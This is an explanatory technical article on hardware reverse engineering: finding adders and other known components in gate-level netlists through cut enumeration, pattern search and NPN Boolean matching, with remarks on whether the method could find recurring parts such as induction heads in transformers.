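# Matching netlist subcircuits against libraries of known components, and whether the method carries over to neural networks

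## What is a netlist, and what does it mean to match one against a library?

A netlist is a list of the logic gates and storage elements in a digital circuit and the wires between them. Chip designers routinely produce netlists when turning a written design into a manufactured chip. Analysts who take finished chips apart also recover a netlist, but theirs has no names or marked boundaries between parts of the design. To make sense of it, they can use library matching, which means comparing pieces of the netlist with a collection of known functions, such as adders, counters and multiplexers (circuits that pass on one of several inputs), and labeling the pieces that match. Some researchers who study neural networks hope to do something similar with the parts of a trained network.

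### Gates, flip-flops and synthesis

Every wire in a digital circuit carries either 0 or 1. A logic gate takes one or more wires as inputs and computes one output. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. A NOT gate inverts its input, and a NAND gate is an AND followed by a NOT. Gates have no memory, so the outputs of a loop-free circuit made only of gates depend only on its present inputs. Engineers call such a circuit combinational.

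Flip-flops give a circuit memory. The common D-type flip-flop copies its input to its output at each tick of a clock and holds that value until the next tick. A register is a row of flip-flops that holds a multibit number. Circuits with flip-flops are sequential, meaning their output depends on what happened earlier. An adder is combinational, but a counter is sequential because it stores the current count in a register, using gates to add one to it.

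Designers almost always describe a large circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and a synthesis program translates the text into gates. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, a chapter from the documentation of the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, gives the example of a line of Verilog that sets y to "a + b" at every rising edge of the clock. Synthesis turns this line into an adder, which computes the sum continuously, followed by flip-flops that capture the result as y. The tool then replaces the adder with gates and simplifies them. Its last step, technology mapping, converts the gates into cells that the factory can make. In some technologies these are only NAND, NOR and NOT gates plus flip-flops, while in others a single cell may replace several gates.

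The structure of the original text gets lost as the design is turned into a chip. The manual for the synthesis tool Yosys gives the example of a small data queue. Its designer wrote one module, addr_gen, which counts through memory addresses, and used it twice, as fifo_writer and fifo_reader. Synthesis tools commonly flatten such a design, replacing each module with its contents so that they can optimise across module boundaries. The two counters are then loose gates and flip-flops in one long list. The tool's files may still hold some of the names, but the chip contains only transistors and metal.

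### Who works backwards, and why

*Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) notes that a recovered netlist lacks meaningful names and comments, module boundaries, and the hierarchy of which modules sit inside which. The paper also describes how analysts recover a netlist. For an ordinary chip, they dissolve or cut away the package, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and use software to stitch the images together and trace cells and wires. For an FPGA, a chip whose logic the owner can reconfigure after manufacture, they decode the configuration file instead. A dishonest factory already has the layout, so it needs neither method.

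*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith et al., 2021) divides chip reverse engineering into netlist extraction, which it describes as rather well understood, and specification discovery, which covers all the work of determining what the chip does from its netlist. Library matching is part of specification discovery, where the survey places most of the open questions.

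Much of the recent interest comes from concern about hardware Trojans, malicious circuitry that someone adds during design or manufacture. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013) point out in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* that several other ways to detect Trojans require either the source code or a chip already known to be clean, and an outside analyst may have neither. Their own analysis assumes only a datasheet, the short public description of what a chip does and what its pins are for. The same analysis can show whether a competitor has copied a protected design and help expose counterfeits. Thieves can also use it, as can attackers who need to understand a design before they can plant a Trojan in it.

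Fyrbiak and colleagues hold that reverse engineering always succeeds if the analyst has enough resources, so the open question is how much time and money it takes. On that view, a matching program is useful to the extent that it saves human work, even if it leaves some gates unexplained.

### One full adder in five gates

The smallest component worth naming in most netlists is the full adder. It adds three bits: a and b, which are one column of two binary numbers, and c, the carry from the column before. It has two outputs, a sum bit s and a new carry, such that a + b + c equals s plus twice the carry. Five gates are enough:

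```
a, b --> XOR --> p          p, c --> XOR --> s
a, b --> AND --> g          p, c --> AND --> h
                            g, h --> OR  --> carry
```

If a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, then p = 0 and g = 1, so s = 0 and h = 0, and the carry is 1. The result is binary 10, or two, which is the correct sum.

Subramanyan and colleagues write the carry function differently, as ab + bc + ca, where a product means AND and a plus sign means OR. The carry is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1. The five-gate version computes the same function. If a and b are equal, p is 0 and the carry is g, which has their shared value and so matches the majority. If a and b differ, g is 0, p is 1 and the carry is c, which determines the majority. A circuit built directly from ab + bc + ca would need three AND gates and some OR gates, but no XOR gates.

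A row of 32 full adders, each passing its carry to the next, makes a 32-bit adder of 160 gates. In a recovered netlist, one of the 32 might look like this, with thousands of unrelated lines in between:

```
n8812 = n0417 XOR n2290
n0093 = n2290 AND n0417
n5520 = n8812 XOR n7016
n3371 = n7016 AND n8812
n1648 = n0093 OR  n3371
```

### What a library search needs

To find that adder, a program needs candidate subcircuits to test, a rule for deciding whether two circuits count as the same, a library of known components, and a way to combine the matches into one description.

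A matching program must first pick candidate subcircuits, because the netlist doesn't mark these five lines as belonging together. Any connected part of the netlist is a subcircuit, and the number of subcircuits grows so quickly with their size that testing them all is infeasible. Practical programs restrict the search, for instance to the logic between a gate and a small set of wires that fully determine its value (a cut).

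A candidate can be matched to a library entry by structure or by function. A structural rule checks whether the two have the same gates, wired in the same way. This rule is simple, but it misses circuits that compute the same function with different gates. For example, the benchmark circuits c499 and c1355 compute the same function, but c499 has 202 gates and c1355 has 546, because c1355 uses four NAND gates in place of each XOR gate in c499. A functional rule compares what the circuits compute, so it can match different implementations of the same function. The comparison is difficult because the netlist doesn't show which of the candidate's wires corresponds to which input of the library function.

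The search can find only components that are in the library, so a missing one stays unlabelled however common it is. This matters less for the parts of a chip that do arithmetic and move data because, as Azriel and colleagues observe, these regular structures can implement only a fairly small set of functions. Control logic, which determines what happens when, looks much closer to random, so a library is less useful there.

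Combining matches can be difficult. To identify an adder from 32 matches for the carry function, someone has to notice that each one feeds the next. The same gates can also have more than one correct match. In the drawing above, the gates that produce p and g form a half adder, a circuit that adds just two bits, and so do the gates that produce s and h. The five gates can therefore be correctly labeled as either a full adder or two half adders and an OR gate. A readable description has to use one of these labels.

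Yosys contains a simple program of this kind. YosysHQ's documentation page *The extract pass* describes a command that takes a file of library modules, finds subcircuits in the design that match any of them, and replaces each match with a single labelled block. The page describes the command as, in a way, the inverse of the tool's mapping command.

### From manual study to borrowed algorithms

The circuits c499 and c1355 belong to ISCAS-85, a benchmark set that engineers have long used to compare methods for testing chips. The set circulated as bare gate-level netlists, the largest with 3,512 gates. Mark Hansen, Hakan Yalcin and John Hayes, at the University of Michigan, set out to recover the designs behind these netlists. They published the study in 1999 and released the recovered designs on a site called *ISCAS High-Level Models*.

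Azriel and colleagues summarise how they worked. They looked for standard components from the manufacturers' databooks of the time. After identifying a block, they searched for more copies of it. They followed shared control signals and groups of parallel wires outward from the parts they already understood. They also used the wire names preserved in the benchmark files.

Some circuits divide neatly into known components. *ISCAS-85 C6288 16x16 Multiplier* shows that 2,406 gates form 240 full and half adders, arranged in a 15 by 16 grid. *High-Level Model of c7552* divides the largest ISCAS-85 circuit into a 34-bit adder, a comparator that contains a second, identical adder, a parity checker, and the multiplexers that feed them.

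The comparator in *c2670 Benchmark Circuit* uses an adder to decide whether a 12-bit number Y is greater than another, X. It inverts every bit of X, which gives 4095 − X, and adds Y. The sum is 4095 + (Y − X), which overflows twelve bits exactly when Y is greater than X, so the adder's carry-out is the result of the comparison. A library search that reported "adder" here would be correct but would miss that the adder is used to compare two numbers.

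The study is weak evidence that the approach works on real chips. The circuits are tiny by modern standards, the analysts had wire names to go on, and everyone already knew that c6288 was a multiplier. Azriel and colleagues add that databook components don't help with automatically synthesised circuits, and that such netlists lack any form of regular structure. The second claim seems too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their own remark that arithmetic circuits are easy to find because their patterns repeat. Synthesis mostly disrupts the repetition of gates, but functions can still repeat. Subramanyan and colleagues rely on this, and describe their matching method as a generalisation of Hansen's search for repeated identical blocks.

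The tools for comparing functions came from technology mapping. A mapping program covers a piece of logic with available cells by going through small groups of gates, working out what each group computes, and checking whether some cell computes the same function. If the library contains the carry function in place of a factory cell, the same procedure searches for adders. Azriel and colleagues therefore call library matching a generalised form of technology mapping, but they stress the difference in scale. A cell has a few inputs and one or two outputs, while the components an analyst cares about may have tens or hundreds of connections.

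The two tasks also differ in what counts as success. A mapping program can use any cover that computes the right function, and the best one is the smallest or fastest. An analyst wants the cover that explains the chip, and an equivalence check can't show which cover does.

Published results in this field call for some caution. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found 30 that had released software, images or other materials. They could reproduce the key results of only seven. The released tools they could obtain ran, but the data or the correct answers to check against were usually missing.

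### Transformers, and the hope of finding known parts in them

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of transformers that much later work builds on.

The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each token is called the residual stream, and layers pass information to one another only through it. The network then converts the final vector at each token into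 a score for every possible next token.

A layer has two halves. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a table of weights, its attention pattern, in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> says how much token i reads from token j. Its output at token i is

W<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>V</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

where x<sub>j</sub> is the residual stream at token j and the two W's are matrices fixed by training. The pattern A settles where information comes from, and the product of the two matrices settles what gets copied and in what form. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up, so a researcher can study them one at a time.

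The second half is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Each of its neurons produces one number, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and they call this a major weakness of the work.

Researchers also use the term "feature" for a direction in the network's internal vectors that stands for something identifiable, such as the presence of a car in a picture. The term is less settled than "gate" or "wire". Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to give, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the concept central yet elusive.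 Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron can't be assumed to carry just one feature.

Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers, hoping to find simple algorithmic patterns that recur in larger ones. They found one candidate, the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever token came next. If a few dozen such parts recurred across models, an analyst could look for them in a new network, as Hansen and his colleagues looked for adders in c6288.

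The first candidates for matching are easier to find in a transformer than in a chip, because the architecture already divides each layer into heads. Deciding whether two heads do the same thing is much harder. A head has no short truth table, and Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the matrices to suit without changing the network's behaviour. Two networks could therefore do the same thing with entirely different weights.

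Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which a patient engineer can translate back into readable code. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he also says the comparison is limited because training goes straight from an objective to parameters, with nothing like source code in between. An analyst who finds an adder in a chip can be fairly sure that someone wrote a plus sign in the source code, or perhaps a greater-than sign in the case of c2670. No one writes an induction head into a network, so if the same head appears in two networks, training produced it both times. Only a comparison of many trained networks can show how often that happens.

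## How are candidate subcircuits found when nothing marks their boundaries?

Even small circuits have too many connected groups of gates to test every one. White (2000), in *Candidate Subcircuit Enumeration for Module Identification in Digital Circuits*, counted 114 connected groups in a one-bit adder, 3,408 in a two-bit adder and 98,922 in a three-bit adder. Counting the connected groups of two or more nodes in a five-gate full adder, with its three inputs included as nodes, also gives 114. Each extra bit multiplies the count by about 29. At that rate, a 32-bit adder would have about 10<sup>47</sup> groups, and the adder may be a tiny part of the chip.

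Almost none of these groups are worth testing. One of the 114, for example, consists of an XOR gate and only one of its two inputs, which together don't compute a meaningful function. Most programs therefore start with single gates instead of groups. For each gate, they look for cuts, which are small sets of wires whose values determine the gate's output.

### Cuts of a gate

In the full adder, a, b and c form a cut of the carry gate because those three bits determine the carry. The wires a and c alone don't form a cut, since b could still change the result. *Factor Cuts* (Chatterjee, Mishchenko and Brayton, 2006) defines a cut as a set of wires that every path from an input of the circuit to the gate must pass through. The gates between the cut and the chosen gate, including the chosen gate itself, are a candidate subcircuit with one output. The search stops at flip-flops because the program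 treats a flip-flop's output as an input of the circuit.

A cut is k-feasible if it has at most k wires. Every gate also has a trivial cut, which consists of only its own output wire. This cut gives no information about the gate, but the procedure uses it to build other cuts.

The program works from the inputs of the circuit towards the outputs, so it already has the cuts of a gate's input wires when it reaches the gate. It takes one cut from each input wire, merges them, and keeps the union if it has no more than k wires. For a gate n with input wires x and y, the set of cuts is

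Φ(n) = { {n} } ∪ { u ∪ v : u ∈ Φ(x), v ∈ Φ(y), |u ∪ v| ≤ k }

An input of the circuit has only its trivial cut.

The full adder is small enough to do by hand. Its gates are p = a XOR b, g = a AND b, h = p AND c, and the carry gate, which is g OR h (the sum gate plays no part here). Suppose k is 6. The cuts of g are {g} and {a, b}, and the cuts of p are {p} and {a, b}. Merging the cuts of p with the single cut of c gives {p, c} and {a, b, c}, so h has those two and {h}. The carry gate reads g and h, and the program merges every cut of one with every cut of the other:

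| | {h} | {p, c} | {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **{g}** | {g, h} | {g, p, c} | {g, a, b, c} |
| **{a, b}** | {a, b, h} | {a, b, p, c} | {a, b, c} |

Two of the six unions, {g, a, b, c} and {a, b, p, c}, are redundant because both contain {a, b, c}, which already determines the carry. A cut that contains another cut is called dominated, and the program deletes it. Chatterjee and colleagues trace these redundant cuts to reconvergent paths, which split and later rejoin. Here a and b reach the carry gate once through g and again through p and h.

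Fully checking every pair of cuts to see whether one contains the other would be slow, so programs give each cut a signature, a short bit pattern with a 1 at each position assigned to one of its wires. If one cut's signature has a 1 where another's has a 0, the second cut can't contain the first, and the program skips the full comparison.

Four cuts remain besides the trivial one. The carry gate computes a different-looking function on each:

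| Cut | Carry as a function of the cut |
|---|---|
| {g, h} | g + h |
| {g, p, c} | g + pc |
| {a, b, h} | ab + h |
| {a, b, c} | ab + bc + ca |

Only the cut {a, b, c} exposes the majority function that identifies the adder. On {g, h}, the gate is an ordinary OR. The two cuts in between have the same form, an AND feeding an OR, which is common in logic unrelated to addition. A single gate can thus correctly match three different library entries.

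The {a, b, c} cut is also the one that survives a change of gates. In a full adder, g and h are never both 1, because g is 1 only when a and b are both 1, and then p is 0, which makes h 0. A synthesis tool could therefore replace the OR gate with an XOR gate without changing what the adder does. The function on {g, h} would change from OR to XOR, but the function on {a, b, c} would still be the majority. If the tool instead built the carry directly from ab + bc + ca, it would remove the wires p and h, and therefore the other three cuts, but {a, b, c} would remain.

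This tolerance is limited because the inputs of the library function have to exist as wires. Some fast adders compute the carry out of the second column directly from the five original inputs, with no wire for the carry between the columns. In that case, no cut of the second carry gate exposes a majority function. A cut of five wires does expose a two-column carry, which a library could include as a separate entry. A three-column carry would need a cut of seven wires. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that in technology mapping, larger cuts make the result depend less on how the logic was originally structured.

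### The cost of larger cuts

A chain of full adders shows why k can't simply be large. If the carry into a column has t cuts, counting the trivial one, then with no limit on k the carry out has 2t + 3. Three of these don't depend on the incoming carry's cuts: the trivial cut, {g, h} and {a, b, h}. The rest come in pairs, because each cut of the incoming carry gives one cut that adds g and p and another that adds a and b. The first incoming carry has one cut, so the carries out of successive columns have 5, 13, 29 and so on, and the 32nd has about 17 billion. With k = 6, the count stops growing at 17, from the third column onwards. With k = 9, it levels off at 61.

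Real designs are in the same range at k = 6. Subramanyan and colleagues measured an average of 15 to 35 six-feasible cuts per gate in the netlists they tested, and report significantly more beyond six. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*, their earlier and shorter account of the same work, lists a floating-point unit with 14,291 gates as its largest test design. At 15 to 35 cuts per gate, that is about 200,000 to 500,000 cuts, which a computer can easily go through.

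Many useful parts have six or fewer inputs. A full adder has three, and a multiplexer that chooses among four wires has six (four data wires and two select wires). A multiplexer that chooses among eight wires has eleven inputs, so no cut limited to six inputs (k = 6) can contain all of it.

Listing every cut is already difficult at nine wires, because the number of cuts with k wires can grow as n<sup>k</sup> in a network of n nodes. Chatterjee and colleagues counted cuts in sixteen benchmark circuits after converting each one to two-input AND gates and inverters. At k = 6, their program found 279,197 cuts in the multiplier c6288 in under a second. At k = 9, it found more than 3.2 million and took over two minutes. The larger figure is an undercount because the program kept at most 2,000 cuts per node, and about 44% of the multiplier's nodes exceeded that limit.

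Results are poor for the multiplier because of reconvergence. About 60% of its nodes feed two or more others, compared with an average of 27% across the sixteen circuits. This is unfortunate for reverse engineering because a multiplier is the sort of large, regular block an analyst would hope to find.

Technology mapping programs have the same difficulty and usually handle it by keeping fewer cuts. In the priority cuts method, a program ranks the cuts of each gate, stores only the best few, and builds the cuts of later gates from those alone. *Efficient Enumeration of Unidirectional Cuts for Technology Mapping of Boolean Networks* (2016) credits the idea to Mishchenko and colleagues, and says it reduces the number of cuts from order n<sup>k</sup> to order n².

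Keeping only the best cuts can discard the ones an analyst needs, because a mapping program that optimizes for speed ranks cuts by how early their wires settle. At the second carry gate of an adder chain, the top-ranked cut consists of the five original inputs, which are all available at once. The cut that exposes the majority function includes the carry from the first column, which settles later, so it ties with ten other cuts for second place and may be dropped, depending on how the program breaks ties. An analyst would rather rank cuts by whether their functions are in the library, but checking that requires the same comparisons the ranking was meant to save. Subramanyan and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping all six-feasible cuts.

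Chatterjee and colleagues propose storing the cuts in factored form, much like writing ab + ac as a(b + c). Their program finds local cuts, which stay within a small tree of gates, and global cuts, which span several trees, and combines the two when it needs others. A faster version, which can't recover every cut, stored about 15% as many cuts at k = 9 and took less than a tenth of the time on average. It still took 70 seconds on the circuit c6288, compared with 126 for ordinary enumeration, because that circuit has so many branching wires that its trees are tiny.

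### Searching for a fixed wiring pattern

A program can also skip cuts and search the netlist for one particular arrangement of gates. This is the subgraph isomorphism problem, which asks for every place where a small graph occurs in a large one, node for node and edge for edge. The problem is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case. Circuits are easier to search than graphs in general because their nodes have types, so an XOR gate in the pattern can only match an XOR gate in the netlist.

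White describes a program called SubGemini, which picks one key node in the pattern and lists all the nodes in the netlist that could correspond to it. To narrow the list, it labels nodes by type and number of connections, then refines each label using the labels of the neighbours. It then examines only the remaining candidates. According to White, programs of this kind can find every copy of a pattern in time proportional to the size of the netlist.

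A pattern search can also handle components with many inputs or several outputs, which are difficult to find with cuts. But it matches structure, so its library would need an entry for every way of building a component, and White doubts that even an extensive library would include them all. Optimisation makes this worse, because a tool that simplifies one copy of an adder to suit its surroundings may leave a pattern that occurs nowhere else.

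Pattern search works well when a subcircuit has few possible versions and they are known. This is true when turning transistors into gates, because factories use a small number of standard layouts for each gate. White also recommends pattern search as a first pass on a gate-level netlist, to clear away stock parts before trying slower methods. For technology mapping, however, *Efficient Enumeration of Unidirectional Cuts for Technology Mapping of Boolean Networks* reports that cut-based methods give far better results than the older graph and tree matching.

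### Enumerating whole components

A cut describes one output, but a full adder has two. The sum gate and the carry gate share the cut {a, b, c}, so a program that looks at each gate separately finds two matches that another step has to join. White's dissertation describes an attempt to find both outputs together. The method enumerates only pieces of the netlist that could plausibly be components, and these can have any number of inputs and outputs.

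Two rules exclude most of the possible pieces. The first is that a piece must contain either all of a gate's inputs or none of them, which excludes the XOR gate with one input missing. This reduces the 114 groups in the full adder to 18. The stricter rule also covers outputs. If a piece contains the node that drives a wire and one of the gates that read it, it must contain all the gates that read it. White calls the pieces that satisfy both rules contained subcircuits, and the full adder has 6: the first half adder, the second half adder, the OR gate, both half adders together, the second half adder with the OR gate, and the full adder itself. Anyone dividing up the circuit by hand would probably consider the same candidates.

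The savings don't last as circuits grow. In a benchmark circuit that White lists at 54 gates, more than 104 million pieces pass the first rule, and finding them took 71 minutes on a workstation of the time. Only 98,322 of them also pass the stricter rule. On an 89-gate circuit, the program did not finish under the first rule alone, though it found 207,149 contained subcircuits in 24 seconds. White also groups pieces with identical wiring so that a program needs to test only one from each group, but the program must still generate all the pieces first.

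The stricter rule can also discard real components. Suppose a processor's arithmetic unit performs both addition and bitwise AND. The wire g in each full adder already carries a AND b, so a synthesis tool might use it for both operations. Then g also feeds logic outside the adder, and the full adder no longer counts as contained. The {a, b, c} cut of the carry gate is unaffected, because a cut doesn't restrict where else the wires inside it go.

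Twenty years later, Chang tried to use cuts to find whole components in *Digital Circuit Reverse Engineering Using Macro block mapping Methods* (2020), a master's thesis at National Taiwan University. Chang's program visits the gates in order and compares the function on each cut with the individual outputs of the library components. When a cut matches one output of, say, a full adder, the program looks for the other output among the later gates. If it finds every output, it collapses the gates into a single block, which leaves fewer nodes to search.

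Chang adds two checks on what counts as a component. The first requires each output to feed at least one gate outside the component. An XOR gate built from simpler gates may contain a gate that computes a AND b, and without this check a program could mistake the two for a half adder. The second check forbids internal wires from feeding anything outside the component, so it would reject the shared adder in the arithmetic unit, as White's rule does.

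Chang tested the program on six benchmark circuits, using six-feasible cuts:

| Circuit | Cells | Components found | Coverage | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c880 | 225 | 22 | 23.1% | 13 |
| c2670 | 327 | 16 | 13.5% | 16.4 |
| c3540 | 559 | 15 | 6.4% | 481 |
| s1238 | 508 | 1 | 0.6% | 123.7 |
| s1423 | 657 | 105 | 59.8% | 10.9 |
| s5378 | 1,132 | no result | no result | over 1,200 |

The method is fast when it finds many components, because the circuit shrinks as it finds them. It found 105 in s1423 but only one in s1238, which took eleven times as long despite being somewhat smaller. When matches were scarce, Chang saw more than 500 cuts at some nodes, and concludes that the method can't scale to circuits with thousands of cells.

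Chang attributes the running time to the number of calls to a slow equivalence checker. Looking for the remaining outputs of each partial match adds to those calls. Cut enumeration is probably not the main cause, since Subramanyan and colleagues also used six-feasible cuts, and their whole analysis of the 14,291-gate floating-point unit, including the searches for counters, registers and memories, took 529 seconds. The cut rule as Chang gives it also has no step for deleting dominated cuts, which may help explain the figure of 500.

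At this stage, Subramanyan and colleagues look only for bitslices, which are one-output functions of at most six inputs. A later step puts the sum and carry of an adder back together. They acknowledge that this approach misses functions of more than six inputs and has difficulty with components whose bitslices don't connect in a clean pattern. For those components, they draw the boundaries around the logic between one multibit word and another.

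## When do two subcircuits count as the same component?

Each cut gives the program a small function to compare with the component library. This comparison, called Boolean matching, tests whether two logic functions are the same apart from the order of their inputs and, in looser versions, apart from the inversion of some inputs or the output. For functions of six or fewer inputs, a program can do this exactly in under a microsecond. Choosing which differences to ignore is harder, because ignoring inversions can make a subtractor match an adder.

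### Truth tables as fingerprints

A function of three inputs has eight input combinations. Its outputs, listed from abc = 111 down to 000, form an eight-bit truth table. Majority, the carry function of a full adder, has the table 11101000, or E8 in hexadecimal. Three-input XOR, the sum function, has 10010110, or 96.

A program can find these tables without simulating the circuit eight times. It starts with the tables of the inputs, which are a = 11110000, b = 11001100 and c = 10101010, and applies each gate to whole tables at once:

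| Wire | Computed as | Truth table | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a XOR b | 00111100 | 3C |
| g | a AND b | 11000000 | C0 |
| h | p AND c | 00101000 | 28 |
| carry | g OR h | 11101000 | E8 |
| s | p XOR c | 10010110 | 96 |

A carry built from ab + bc + ca has different intermediate truth tables, but its final table is also E8. The table depends only on what the subcircuit computes, so it works as a fingerprint. Its length doubles with each extra input. A table for six inputs takes 64 bits, which fit in one machine word, while a table for sixteen takes 65,536.

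### Input order and inversion

The netlist doesn't show which wire corresponds to input a. This makes no difference for majority or XOR, whose tables stay the same in any input order. But for ab + c, the program may get the table EA, EC or F8, depending on the order in which it lists the three wires. Two functions are P-equivalent if reordering the inputs of one gives the other, so these three tables belong to the same class.

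NPN-equivalence also allows the program to invert any of the inputs and the output (N stands for negation and P for permutation). With n inputs there are n! orders, 2<sup>n</sup> ways to invert the inputs and two choices for the output, which gives 2<sup>n+1</sup> · n! transformations in all. That is 96 for three inputs and 92,160 for six.

The looser the rule, the fewer classes remain:

| Inputs | All functions | Classes up to input order | Classes up to order and input inversion | NPN classes |
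|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 80 | 22 | 14 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,984 | 402 | 222 |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 37,333,248 | 1,228,158 | 616,126 |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 4.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

The last column comes from *Number of NPN-equivalence classes of Boolean functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The column before it comes from OEIS entry *A000616*. The counts up to input order follow from Burnside's lemma, a standard formula for counting things up to symmetry.

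Yuval Filmus's *NPN equivalence classes of Boolean functions* lists every class up to five inputs. A complete list for six inputs would be impractically long, but a component library doesn't need one, because real circuits use very few of the possible functions. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Exact NPN Classification with Influence-aided Canonical Form*, took 1,054,270 six-input functions from the cuts of a standard benchmark set, and these fell into only 2,339 NPN classes.

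### One representative per class

Trying all 92,160 transformations against every library entry would be slow. Programs instead use a fixed rule to choose one member of each class as its canonical form, and compare only the canonical forms. The simplest rule chooses the member whose truth table, read as a binary number, is smallest.

For majority, the 96 transformations produce only eight different tables: 17, 2B, 4D, 71, 8E, B2, D4 and E8. There are so few because all six input orders give the same table, and because inverting all three inputs has the same effect as inverting the output. The smallest is 17, so 17 is the canonical form. The program computes the canonical form of each library function once and stores the results in an index. It then computes the canonical form of each cut's function and looks it up. (This works because the transformations are finite in number, whereas one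 can rotate the weights of an attention head by any angle.)

The remaining cost is in finding the canonical form. Programs reduce it with signatures, properties of a function that change in a known way when someone reorders or inverts its wires. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Count the ones in the truth table. Inverting the output turns k ones into 2<sup>n</sup> − k, so the program chooses the version with fewer ones.
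2. For each input, count the ones in the half of the table where that input is 1 and in the half where it is 0. These are the cofactor counts. Inverting the input swaps them, so the program chooses the version with fewer ones in the first half. It then sorts the inputs by their counts, which leaves only inputs with equal counts to reorder.
3. Find inputs that can trade places without changing the function, and skip the orders that differ only in such trades.
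4. Try every combination that the first three steps left open, and keep the smallest table.

The truth table for majority has four ones in eight entries, so the first step is inconclusive. For each input, the first half has three ones and the second half has one, so the second step inverts all three inputs. The inputs are interchangeable, so only one order remains, and the program reaches 17 after examining one candidate instead of 96.

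Some functions leave more candidates to check. Zhang, Ni and colleagues give the example of a six-input multiplexer that uses four control wires to choose between two data wires. The cofactor counts separate the two data wires from each other and from the control wires, but all four control wires have equal counts. Two of the control wires are interchangeable once the program inverts one of them, which leaves 3! orders times 2<sup>3</sup> choices of inversion, or 48 candidates.

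They add a signature called influence, the number of times that flipping one input, with the others held fixed, flips the output. The control wires have influences of 10, 6, 2 and 2, which settles their order and leaves eight candidates. Influence helps with order because inverting a wire doesn't change its influence.

Using signatures this way may discard the smallest truth table in the class before the last step. Zhang, Ni and colleagues therefore define their canonical form by signatures first and use the truth table only to break ties. The resulting representative may not have the smallest table, but this doesn't matter as long as every member of the class leads to the same representative.

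The faster of their two versions classified the million six-input functions in 0.47 seconds, or about 0.45 microseconds each. It took 1,082 seconds to classify 127,102 sixteen-input functions, or about 8.5 milliseconds each, while the best earlier exact method took 5,979 seconds. Exact comparison therefore takes very little time at the cut sizes that most matching programs use.

A program can also skip the last step and compare only signatures. *Rethinking NPN Classification from Face and Point Characteristics of Boolean Functions* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that does this. Equivalent functions always have equal signatures, but some non-equivalent functions do too, so the classifier can merge classes that should be separate. It made no errors on the paper's test functions with up to seven inputs. For those with ten inputs, it found 184,796 classes instead of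 the correct 184,832.

By contrast, *GNN-NPN* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that can miss matches but can't create false ones. The network predicts a transformation that should bring a circuit's function close to its canonical form, and a conventional search then refines the result. Every transformation keeps the function in its class, so a bad prediction can't merge two different functions, though it can leave two equivalent ones unmatched. For functions with twelve inputs, the method found 26,512 classes when there were actually 26,495.

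In reverse engineering, a failed merge seems less harmful than a false one, because it leaves a component unlabelled and an analyst will still look at it, whereas a false merge gives a subcircuit the wrong label. The network has no clear speed advantage. At sixteen inputs, it took about 7.5 milliseconds per function with a graphics processor, compared with 8.5 for the exact method. Cao and colleagues report that exact methods ran out of time above twelve inputs, but they left out of their comparison the exact methods that Zhang, Ni and colleagues had already run at sixteen.

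### Adders that look like subtractors

One column of a subtractor computes a − b − c, where c is the borrow from the column before. Its difference bit is a XOR b XOR c, the same function as an adder's sum bit, so only the borrow distinguishes a subtractor column from an adder column. The column borrows from the next one when at least two of NOT a, b and c are 1, so its borrow output is majority(NOT a, b, c), with the truth table 8E.

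That table is one of the eight in the NPN class of majority. The second step of the canonical procedure inverts b and c, which gives 17, the same result as for the adder's carry. An NPN rule therefore can't distinguish a subtractor from an adder. P-equivalence splits the same eight tables into four classes:

| Function | Tables |
|---|---|
| Carry | E8 |
| Inverted carry | 17 |
| Borrow | 8E, B2, D4 |
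| Inverted borrow | 2B, 4D, 71 |

Subramanyan and colleagues used the strict rule, which ignores only input order, but they reported a combined count of 37 for the adders and subtractors in their floating-point unit.

The strict rule can mislabel or miss parts of an adder. Inverting all three inputs of a majority function inverts its output, so a circuit can omit the inverters between columns and let every second carry wire hold the inverted carry. If a wire n holds the inverted carry into some column, the carry out on the cut {a, b, n} is majority(a, b, NOT n), which is P-equivalent to a borrow. A strict program would label this column as part of a subtractor, and would leave the next column unmatched unless the library had an entry for the inverted carry.

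The choice of rule can change the number of matches a search finds by more than a factor of ten. In *BoolE*, Yin, Song and colleagues (2025) searched multipliers for full adders and counted exact matches separately from matches up to NPN-equivalence, the looser rule. One 128-bit multiplier had 16,128 full adders in its original design. After they converted it into factory cells, ABC, a widely used academic synthesis program, found 10,942 full adders under the looser rule and about 770 under the exact one. When they instead applied a logic optimisation step to multipliers of ten sizes, from 8 to 128 bits, the exact search found no full adders in any of them.

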